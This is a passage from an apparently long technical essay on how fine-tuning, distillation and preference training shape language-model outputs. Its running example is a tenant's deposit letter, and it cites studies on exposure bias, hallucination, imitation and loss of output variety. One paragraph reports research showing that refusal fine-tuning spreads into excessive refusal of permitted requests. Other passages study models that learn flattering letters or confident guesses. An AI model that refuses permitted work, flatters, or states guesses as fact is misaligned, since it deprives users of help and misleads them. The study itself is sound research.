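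### No example of what to avoid

Even if every demonstration is good, the model sees only what to write. Probabilities over all answers add up to one, so making the demonstration more likely must make the remaining answers less likely as a whole. It need not make each of them less likely. Suppose that a base model drifts off task nine times out of ten when it receives the tenant's message, and that fine-tuning on good letters changes its behaviour as follows:

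| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Off task | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Good letter | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Bad letter | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The penalty for good letters as a group has fallen from 3.00 nats to 0.69. Good letters are now ten times as likely, which is a real gain for the tenant, but bad letters are also six times as likely. The loss depends only on the 0.50 total probability of good letters, so it would still be 0.69 if the model had put 0.30 on off-task responses and 0.20 on bad letters.

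Jiang and colleagues describe an equivalence that illustrates the same point. Fine-tuning on a demonstration follows the same gradient as reinforcement learning in which the reward is one divided by the answer's probability if the answer matches the demonstration exactly, and zero otherwise. A letter that says "repaid", a letter that says "90 days" and a letter that threatens the landlord all get zero reward.

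In a pilot experiment for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has a chosen and a rejected reply for each prompt. They trained only on the chosen replies and tracked the probability of both. The rejected replies became more likely along with the chosen ones, and some ended up more likely than the chosen reply to the same prompt.

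Hong and colleagues blame the loss, which has no term that penalizes a rejected reply. That cannot be the full explanation, because each step lowers the scores of the tokens that the demonstration did not use at that position, as the example with "30" and "90" showed. This effect alone would make rejected replies less likely, so something else must raise their probability by more than the softmax lowers it.

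### How similar answers rise together

Ren and Sutherland trace the rise to the shared weights. They write the effect of one training step on any other answer as, approximately,

change in log-probability = −η × A × K × G

Here η is the step size, and G is the prediction minus the target for the demonstration, which sets the strength of the update. K measures how much a weight update made for one text changes the model's scores for another, so it acts as a measure of how similar the two texts are to the model. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. They first show the effect on handwritten digits. Training a network on images of a 4 raises the probability it assigns to 4 when given an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

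To test this on language models, they took 5,000 examples from each of two datasets of paired replies, including the dialogue data that Hong and colleagues used. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on only the preferred reply in each pair. They prepared up to 14 types of answer for 500 of the prompts and measured the log-probability of each type every 25 updates.

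| Answer to a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | Rises throughout |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rewordings of the demonstration | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The demonstration for another training prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |
| The demonstration's words in random order | Falls throughout |

In one run, the average log-probability of the demonstrations rose from −130 to −90 within eight passes over the data. A rise of 40 nats multiplies a probability by about 10¹⁷. The scrambled sentences resemble no normal text, so they show the downward pressure by itself. Rejected answers are ordinary English on the right topic, so at first their similarity to the demonstration raises their probability by more than the downward pressure lowers it. As the model comes to predict the demonstrations well,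 G shrinks and this lift weakens, until the downward pressure exceeds it and the rejected answers become less likely.

This differs from the pilot experiment, in which the rejected replies became more probable along with the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues may have stopped training during the early phase, or their model may have behaved differently. Either way, the later fall is little evidence that the model prefers good answers, because rewordings of the demonstration also become less probable, and many of those are good answers. Longer training concentrates probability on the exact strings in the dataset and takes it from good and bad alternatives alike.

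The training does favour good alternatives a little. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of the demonstration lost probability more slowly than the model's own original answer, which served as the baseline, while rewordings of the rejected answer did not. They also compared rewordings that kept the meaning but changed the words with rewordings that kept the form but changed the meaning. The model usually gave the second kind the higher probability. This may be partly because the second kind shares more words with the original, but a letter with "90" in place of "30" is also a rewording of that kind.

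Fine-tuning also makes answers to other prompts more likely, which suggests a second way a model could come to write letter C. If the fine-tuning data include another tenant's letter about a 90-day notice period, training on that letter makes its phrases more likely after other prompts, including this tenant's. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) proposes this as a possible explanation for one kind of false statement, in which a model reuses words that were right in a different context. One example is a line of code that imports a function named "fscore" from a software library that has no such function, possibly because forum posts about the library use that word. The measurements show that particular misplaced answers become more likely, but not how often a model writes one.

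Ren and Sutherland also used only small models, and they assume that the relative similarities between texts stay fairly stable during training. They could check this assumption only indirectly in language models because the full calculation takes too much compute. Still, their main prediction, that training on one answer also makes similar answers more likely, held in every model they tried.

The same spreading happens when the demonstrations are refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 700 harmful requests from a single category, each paired with a refusal, and included no requests to comply with. The models became more likely to refuse in general, even well outside that category. This was a baseline for a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to tune it for each category. But such data contain nothing to show where refusing should stop. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*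 (2026) studies excessive refusal with Ren and Sutherland's formula, simplified to the first token of the answer, and its remedy is to train on contrasts.

### What perfect demonstrations would require

A defender of demonstrations could reply that the data were too few or too poor, and in principle that is right. The loss reaches its minimum only when the model's distribution equals that of the people who wrote the demonstrations. If those people never write a bad letter, then moving the 0.30 probability on bad letters in the earlier example to good letters lowers the loss. At the minimum, the model writes no bad letters, even though nobody labelled any letter as bad.

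To get there, a developer would need writers whose letters are acceptable and come in the proportions that users would want, for every kind of request. The model would also have to match those proportions closely, but the loss penalizes rare failures only slightly. Writing a threatening letter 1% of the time adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per demonstration, to the loss of an otherwise perfect model. Raising the probability of "returned" from 0.50 to 0.505 would lower the loss by about as much.

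The number of demonstrations also limits what they can show about rare bad answers. If a source produces 300 good letters in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it writes bad ones less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 good letters, more than twice as many demonstrations as InstructGPT had for all kinds of requests. Repeating the same examples does not help, because extra passes mostly fit the model more tightly to those examples, according to measurements by Zhang and colleagues and by Ren and Sutherland.

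These numbers leave out how models generalize from one kind of request to another. Jiang and colleagues cite a model that did well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which would be impossible without such generalization. Generalization helps a great deal with letter D, because a million varied demonstrations without a single threat are strong evidence against threats in any letter. It helps less with letter C, because "90" would be right if the lease had said so, and the model has to get the number from this particular prompt.

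## When demonstrations do not fit what the model knows or writes

A person or another model writes the demonstrations, which causes two mismatches. In training, the model continues that author's text, but in use it continues its own. A demonstration may also contain facts the model has not learned, so copying it would mean stating something the model has no basis for.

### Continuing someone else's text

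Because of teacher forcing, a model fine-tuned on a letter that says "within 30 days" practises continuing the letter only after the right number. In use, it may write "90" and then have to continue a letter unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The classical result on the subject comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, we might expect Tε mistakes. But one mistake can put the car on the grass, where the expert never drove and the learner has no examples to follow. In the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at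 step t then spoils all the steps from t to T, and adding this up over every t gives about T²ε/2. The general bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1.

In a letter of 150 tokens with an ε of 0.1%, isolated errors would average 0.15 per letter, while the bound allows 22.5. Errors do compound this badly in some problems. If each output should repeat the one before, for example, a slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for such a case that gives about 10 expected mistakes in 150 steps.

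Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner and repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. If the expert could get back on course after a mistake, so that each mistake adds at most u to the total loss, the extra loss is about uTε. For the letter, this is 0.45 when u = 3. If nobody could recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

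### Do errors compound in language models?

In 2023, Yann LeCun made the simpler argument that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, that probability is 86% for 150 tokens and 22% for 1,500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this assumes errors are independent, whereas a language model can read back what it has written. It also cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text.

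The quadratic bound also depends on how one measures errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound comes from counting disagreements step by step. Minimizing the fine-tuning loss instead fits the distribution of complete answers. If the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same weights at every step, and the score for a whole answer stays within a fixed range, then the error shrinks with more demonstrations at a rate that does not depend on answer length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

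A small model usually cannot represent a much stronger one exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training may then settle on a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the answer's length. They measure error as a squared distance between distributions of answers. They also prove that no objective made of token-by-token losses avoids this problem in every case, even when applied to the learner's own text. Teacher forcing does not cause the problem by itself, but it can when the model fits imperfectly, as real models always do.

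Measurements on small models that imitate larger ones support this. *DistillLens* (2026) compares the two models' predictions along text the small one wrote, then subtracts the error expected without exposure bias. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that also process images, using 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the error on the model's own text and that on reference text widened with length.

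Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's mistakes lead it to make more. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but did worse after one with errors.

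This fits Chakrabarti's finding that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely. Training a model to continue text plausibly teaches it to predict more errors in a text that already has some. How much this matters depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models and found that a written counter, which only had to increase by one each time, remained reliable where the running total had failed.

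Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. They also note that the history omits the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the history helped models that do not reason first, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

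*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the usual case for practice on one's own mistakes applies to language models. A driver can learn to steer back onto the road, but a language model cannot take back a token unless someone gives it a way to backtrack. This is right for some errors. Once the letter says "90 days", the model can only add "sorry, 30 days", and no tenant would want to send that letter, so u stays large. An awkward opening does much less harm. A model that reasons first can effectively backtrack by writing "90" in its notes, checking the lease and putting "30" in the letter. Even without reasoning first, practice could teach a model not to follow one false date with another.

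### Stating what the model does not know

Suppose the writer of a demonstration letter adds that local law entitles the tenant to double the deposit. The writer knows this law. If the model does not, it can still learn that such letters cite a law and a penalty, and it may invent both when it writes for the next tenant.

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman attributed one type of false statement to "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty, according to The Decoder. He argued that a small amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mostly teaches the model how to turn the knowledge it has into answers. If the model lacks the knowledge behind a demonstrated answer, training on that answer teaches it to guess. If the demonstrated answer is "I don't know" but the model has the knowledge, training teaches it to withhold the answer. The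 right demonstration therefore depends on the model's knowledge, which the writer cannot see.

For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions, and the writers say "I don't know" to 30% of them, with no relation to what the model knows. A model that copies this pattern withholds a correct answer on 18% of the questions and guesses on 28%.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They asked the model short factual questions, each with ten different sets of worked examples, and took its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact counted as unknown if the model never got it right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest into three grades, from facts the model always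 got right to facts it got right only in some random samples. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets from each category and tested it on other questions.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on the best-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
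| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, here after five to ten passes. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so most of the harm came later. In mixed data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference with early stopping but helped a lot after 50 passes. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis for them, as Schulman had suggested.

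Later work favours a different explanation for the lost facts. New facts seem to overwrite similar old ones, much as training on one answer raises the probability of similar answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same decline in newer models, with accuracy on known facts falling from 93% to 78% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also taught the model facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If the model were learning to guess, both kinds should lower its accuracy equally. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. For names between these two extremes, tested with 10,000 facts each, the loss rose steadily with how closely the model's internal representation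 of the new names resembled that of real cities.

This explains errors about facts the model once knew. Schulman's argument also covers questions the model could never answer, which Kaplan and colleagues did not test. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way as the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it. If those examples give confident guesses, the model will also guess confidently when a question is unfamiliar.

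Gekhman and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. This gives the following shares of all questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
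| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but correct answers fell too, by almost seven points. So the model withheld some correct answers it could have given, even though the labels came from careful tests of its knowledge. A person who writes demonstrations without such tests would probably do worse.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalized, which neither the demonstrations nor their loss can determine. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. The guessing model in the table would win by 43.0 to 36.3. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would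 score −14.0 and the more cautious model 13.9.

### Imitating ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out, many developers fine-tuned open models on its answers, and some reported that their models had nearly caught up. Vicuna's developers put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad collection, ShareGPT-Mix, included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

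Style accounted for much of this. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. That was close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But in one example, the imitation model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer about two reinforcement learning methods and got everything wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant knowledge could easily miss such errors.

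The scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, were less flattering:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix (broad) | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the test. Broad imitation lowered the other models' scores, possibly in part because a conversational style does not suit a test that requires an exact match. Training on about 6,000 examples in the style of the test closed much of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. Imitation also made the models less toxic, so its effects went beyond format. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. They also used Schulman's argument to warn that imitating a better-informed model may teach a model to guess.

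That conclusion was about the models and datasets of 2023, and developers have kept training on stronger models' outputs. Tülu 3, for example, had more than ten times as many demonstrations as ShareGPT-Mix. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation, training one model on another's outputs or probabilities, as a normal way to pass abilities between models and from one training stage to the next.

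Fine-tuning on demonstrations can still make a model less accurate. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, one of the early imitation datasets, the share of its answers that a judge model preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on a set of facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the same model, the judge preferred 52.3% of the answers and factual accuracy rose to 85.2%. So a model can copy a better style without becoming less accurate, at least in this small experiment.

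### A teacher that corrects the model's own text

On-policy distillation keeps the stronger model as a teacher but lets the student write the text. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. For a student q and a teacher p, a common form of the loss is

L = Σ KL(q(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)), with the sum running over the tokens of an answer y that the student wrote

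This is the reverse of the KL divergence in pre-training, so it weights each token by the student's probability and heavily penalizes the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single demonstration. In the earlier example, the model was split evenly between "returned" and "repaid", and between "30" and "90", and ordinary fine-tuning penalized it equally for both. If the teacher also splits evenly between the verbs but gives "30" a probability of 0.99, the verbs add nothing to the loss and the number adds 1.61 nats. The loss now depends on how strongly the teacher favors one word over the other, which a single letter could not show. If the student does write "90", the teacher's probabilities can also show how best to continue from there, as the expert's actions do in DAgger.

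Some methods don't need a stronger teacher. Kaplan and colleagues describe one from 2026, SDFT, in which the teacher is the model itself with an expert demonstration added to its prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on text the student wrote without seeing the demonstration. Several studies cited by Swamy and colleagues found that interactive versions of fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

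Sampling from the student does not by itself explain such gains. SPIN, an earlier method, trains a model to prefer each demonstration over its own answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of SPIN has the same average update as ordinary fine-tuning, because penalizing all of the model's samples equally has no effect on average. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the teacher scores the samples token by token.

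On-policy distillation removes the mismatch between the text a model sees in training and the text it sees in use. Errors may still compound, because the limit that Rohatgi and colleagues proved also covers token-by-token losses on the student's own text. The method also trains the student only on what it already writes. As Zhao and colleagues note, outside examples can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce alone. A base model that goes off task nine times out of ten would probably benefit from demonstrations first.

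The knowledge mismatch can also remain. A teacher that knows the local housing law will cite it and is unlikely to put much probability on "I don't know", even when the student doesn't know the law. In SDFT, the demonstration in the teacher's prompt may contain facts that the student lacks.

The student also learns the teacher's preferences, including any preference for flattering letters like B. A developer who wants fewer such letters needs a teacher that already favours A, and the strong models used as teachers have usually had preference training themselves.

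## Many acceptable answers, and differences of style among them

The tenant's letter could be written well in thousands of ways, and most requests to chatbots also have many good answers. After ruling out the wrong and dangerous answers, a developer still has to decide which of the good ones the model should give, how long they should be and what tone they should have.

### How often a request has a single answer

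*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often people ask chatbots for something that has more than one acceptable answer. The researchers took 37,426 requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, keeping only English, non-toxic requests of 15 to 200 characters. They had GPT-4o sort these requests. It marked 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that several different answers could be equally valid, and 8,817 as closed, such as yes-or-no questions. The other 2,539 were presumably greetings, questions about the model and gibberish. Leaving those out, about three in four requests were open-ended. The researchers named the set of open-ended requests Infinity-Chat.

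The exact share depends on how one classifies the requests. The closed group includes well-scoped writing tasks, although even a well-scoped letter has many good wordings. On the other hand, the length limit excludes requests with a pasted document or program, which may more often have an answer that someone can check.

Of the open-ended requests, 58.0% asked for creative content, 23.6% involved explaining a concept, 23.5% developing a skill, 22.6% analysis and interpretation, 22.2% hypothetical scenarios, and 15.2% brainstorming. One request can belong to several categories. These figures are rough, because people agreed with GPT-4o's category labels only about three-quarters of the time.

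Jiang and colleagues also asked people to check 100 of the requests, with three people for each. The majority called 89% of them open-ended. The participants then estimated how many different, reasonable answers each request could have:

| Reasonable answers | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 18.7% |
| 3 to 10 | 31.9% |
| 10 to 20 | 14.7% |
| More than 20 | 34.7% |

They often disagreed about this too. For one request, one person estimated fewer than three reasonable answers and the other two more than twenty.

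### What one example leaves open

Suppose a request has 20 equally good kinds of answer and the developer, as usual, collects a demonstration of only one. The demonstration shows that this kind is acceptable, but not whether the other 19 are. Maximum likelihood training even penalizes a model for giving the other good kinds. A model that always gives the demonstrated kind has no loss on the choice of kind, while a model that gives all 20 equally often has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats.

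More demonstrations of the same request would help, but if writers picked among the 20 kinds at random, the developer would need about 72 on average to see each kind at least once. In practice, the model also generalizes from other letters, which makes up for much of the shortage of demonstrations.

We still could not rank the 20 kinds from the 72 demonstrations. If twelve writers open by citing the lease and three open with the date of the move, the counts show only which opening is more common among writers, and readers may prefer the rarer one.

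Developers run into the same difficulty when they measure a model against example answers. A common score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words, or sequences of words, that a text shares with a reference written by a person. Take "The lease says the deposit will be returned within 30 days" as the reference:

| Sentence to score | Shared words | Shared pairs of neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|
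| "The lease says the deposit will be returned within 90 days." | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| "Under our agreement, you had 30 days to repay my deposit." | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |

The false sentence scores 0.91 on single-word overlap and the true one scores 0.27. Adding more references would raise the true sentence's score but would not lower the false one's. ROUGE can still detect a summary unrelated to its article, but it is bad at choosing between two competent summaries, and models now mostly produce competent ones.

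Stiennon and colleagues described ROUGE as a rough proxy for summary quality. In their experiments, a reward model trained on human comparisons predicted people's choices between summaries better than ROUGE did. People also judged summaries optimized for the reward model's score to be better than summaries optimized for ROUGE.

### When annotators disagree

Comparisons record the preferences of particular people. Most datasets have only a few judgements for each item, but Jiang and colleagues collected 25 to see how much people's judgements varied. For each of 50 requests, annotators rated 15 answers and compared ten pairs of answers, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons in total. The annotators disagreed widely on many pairs. On some, their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

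A split like this is easy to miss with only a few annotators. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another. A single annotator picks the less popular answer 40% of the time. The majority of three annotators picks it 35% of the time, and the majority of 25 picks it about 15% of the time.

Careful instructions do not remove the disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the pairs in a test set. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, even though they had defined the task. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

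An even split can mean that people find the answers about equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one the model gives. It can also mean that half of them strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, so that any fixed choice disappoints many users. Researchers can tell these cases apart if annotators can mark how strong their preference is, as they could for Infinity-Chat, but not if the dataset records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

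Automatic scores match people's ratings less well when answers are similar in quality or when people disagree about them. Jiang and colleagues found this by comparing people's average ratings with the scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. Part of the drop for answers of similar quality is to be expected. Without the very good and very bad answers, the remaining differences in people's ratings are small and mostly noise, so any score would correlate less well with them. But a reward model still gives different scores to two answers that people rate equally, and training on those scores favours one answer without support from people's ratings.

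### Whether models all answer alike

Even when a request has more than 20 reasonable answers, a model that answers it repeatedly often gives similar ones. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 Infinity-Chat requests from more than 70 models, and described 25 of these models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction to those of texts with similar meanings, and averaged the cosine similarity between answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average for a single model was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

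Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave answers that seemed to form just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A sampling method designed to increase variety only partly reduced the repetition, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. The paper argued from this that more general solutions would have to come from training.

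In September 2026, critics re-examined these results using answers from 43 of the models, which the original team had shared with them. They also collected new answers from 15 models and found about the same average similarity, 0.805. The measurement therefore holds up, but the critics disputed what it means.

The critics first dispute that the time metaphors form two clusters. When a language model labelled the image in each of the original metaphors, 90% contained a river, 4.5% a thief and only about 3% any kind of weaving, followed by a long tail of rarer images. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, although the metaphors still vary little. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried, so it exaggerates the general lack of variety.

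The objection to the baseline matters more. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief are different ideas, but both produce short sentences about time. When two answers to the same request had different ideas, the critics found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% in the original work. Models do repeat themselves, since their answers score above 0.8 two to three times as often as they would if the ideas always differed, but the baseline of 0.1 greatly overstates the repetition.

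Neither side has measured how similar people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might do so almost as often as the models.

One sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other ways of getting variety without retraining. The critics asked for metaphors in five other ways, for example by telling the model to draw on an unexpected domain. All five made the answers more varied by most of the embedding measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

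A model can give a good answer and still repeat it too often. "Time is a river" is an acceptable metaphor, and a person who asks once has no reason to mind that others received it too. But repetition is a problem for someone who wants ten ideas, or for a teacher with thirty essays to read.

### Which training stage narrows the range

Much of this sameness appears before preference training, which people often blame for it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and continued with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero, mentioned earlier, had only reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16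 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version | Change after demonstrations | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's variety. Instruct started from a model that had only 38% left, so its own demonstrations raised the figure to 62% before DPO lowered it again. Demonstrations can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the answers include written-out reasoning.

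Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On one programming test, more than nine-tenths of the loss came from removing wrong solutions, but on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. For short stories, the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety, but its stories won only half of their comparisons, and it solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

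*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found the same early narrowing in larger and smaller versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. After instruction fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most of the Infinity-Chat requests tested, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. Responses with different ideas can also reach 0.7, so that value means little by itself, but the comparison between stages does not depend on the threshold.

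Fortier and colleagues then tested whether demonstrations create the favourite answers or only bring them out. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general demonstrations and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model developed a favourite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of these images had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92% across the topics. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model instead wrote about a river in 48% of its answers. The researchers had to repeat such an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model used it.

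Even the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, converged without further training when "Sure! Happy to help." came before the prompt, comparing time to a river in 87% of its responses. The favoured metaphors seem to come largely from pre-training, though five metaphor topics and one fine-tuned model are limited evidence for a general rule.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) supports the same conclusion with much simpler requests, which 105 models answered with a single word. Fine-tuning raised the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the models' most common one from 23% to 54%, the largest increase at any stage of its training. Some of that increase comes from a base model learning to answer at all. But when the researchers looked at probabilities instead of sampled answers, base models already ranked the most common answer first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared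 with 17% by chance.

The pattern does not always hold. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the training stage that most narrowed OLMo-2's stories varied with the training recipe and the size of the model. A separate comparison in the paper used the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among. It was 2.35 after fine-tuning and fell to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Stiennon and colleagues used.

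In these experiments, fine-tuning made a model favor one acceptable answer over others more strongly. The model picked the image of a river, which pre-training had made likely, although nobody had judged it better than the image of a thief.

### Length, layout and tone

Letters A and B make the same correct claim against the landlord. They differ in length and flattery, and could also differ in layout, such as whether they present the facts in a paragraph or a bulleted list. A model learns such habits easily from demonstrations, as the models trained to imitate ChatGPT did.

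Fine-tuning can also teach a style that depends on the prompt. If writers use numbered steps for recipes and plain paragraphs for letters of condolence, the model can learn to do the same. But it cannot adapt its style to a preference that the prompt doesn't indicate. Suppose half of the people who ask how to appeal against a parking fine want one sentence and half want every step, but all use the same wording. If 70% of the demonstrations are long, the model gives 70% of each group a long answer, and half of all users get the length they wanted, as they would with any other mixture of long and short answers.

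Comparisons do not reveal who is asking either. They can show which style more people prefer, which is useful for choosing a default, but a simple vote does not measure how much each person cares. Suppose 60% of users prefer the short answer because it saves them a minute, and 40% prefer the long one because it saves them an hour. The short answer wins the vote, although the long one would save far more time in total.

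Length is the easiest of these qualities to measure, and it can account for a good part of what looks like better writing. In the summarization experiments, where nearly all the summaries were short, it explained about a third of the advantage of training on comparisons over fine-tuning alone. An evaluator who ranks chatbots by people's votes can estimate such an effect with a regression:

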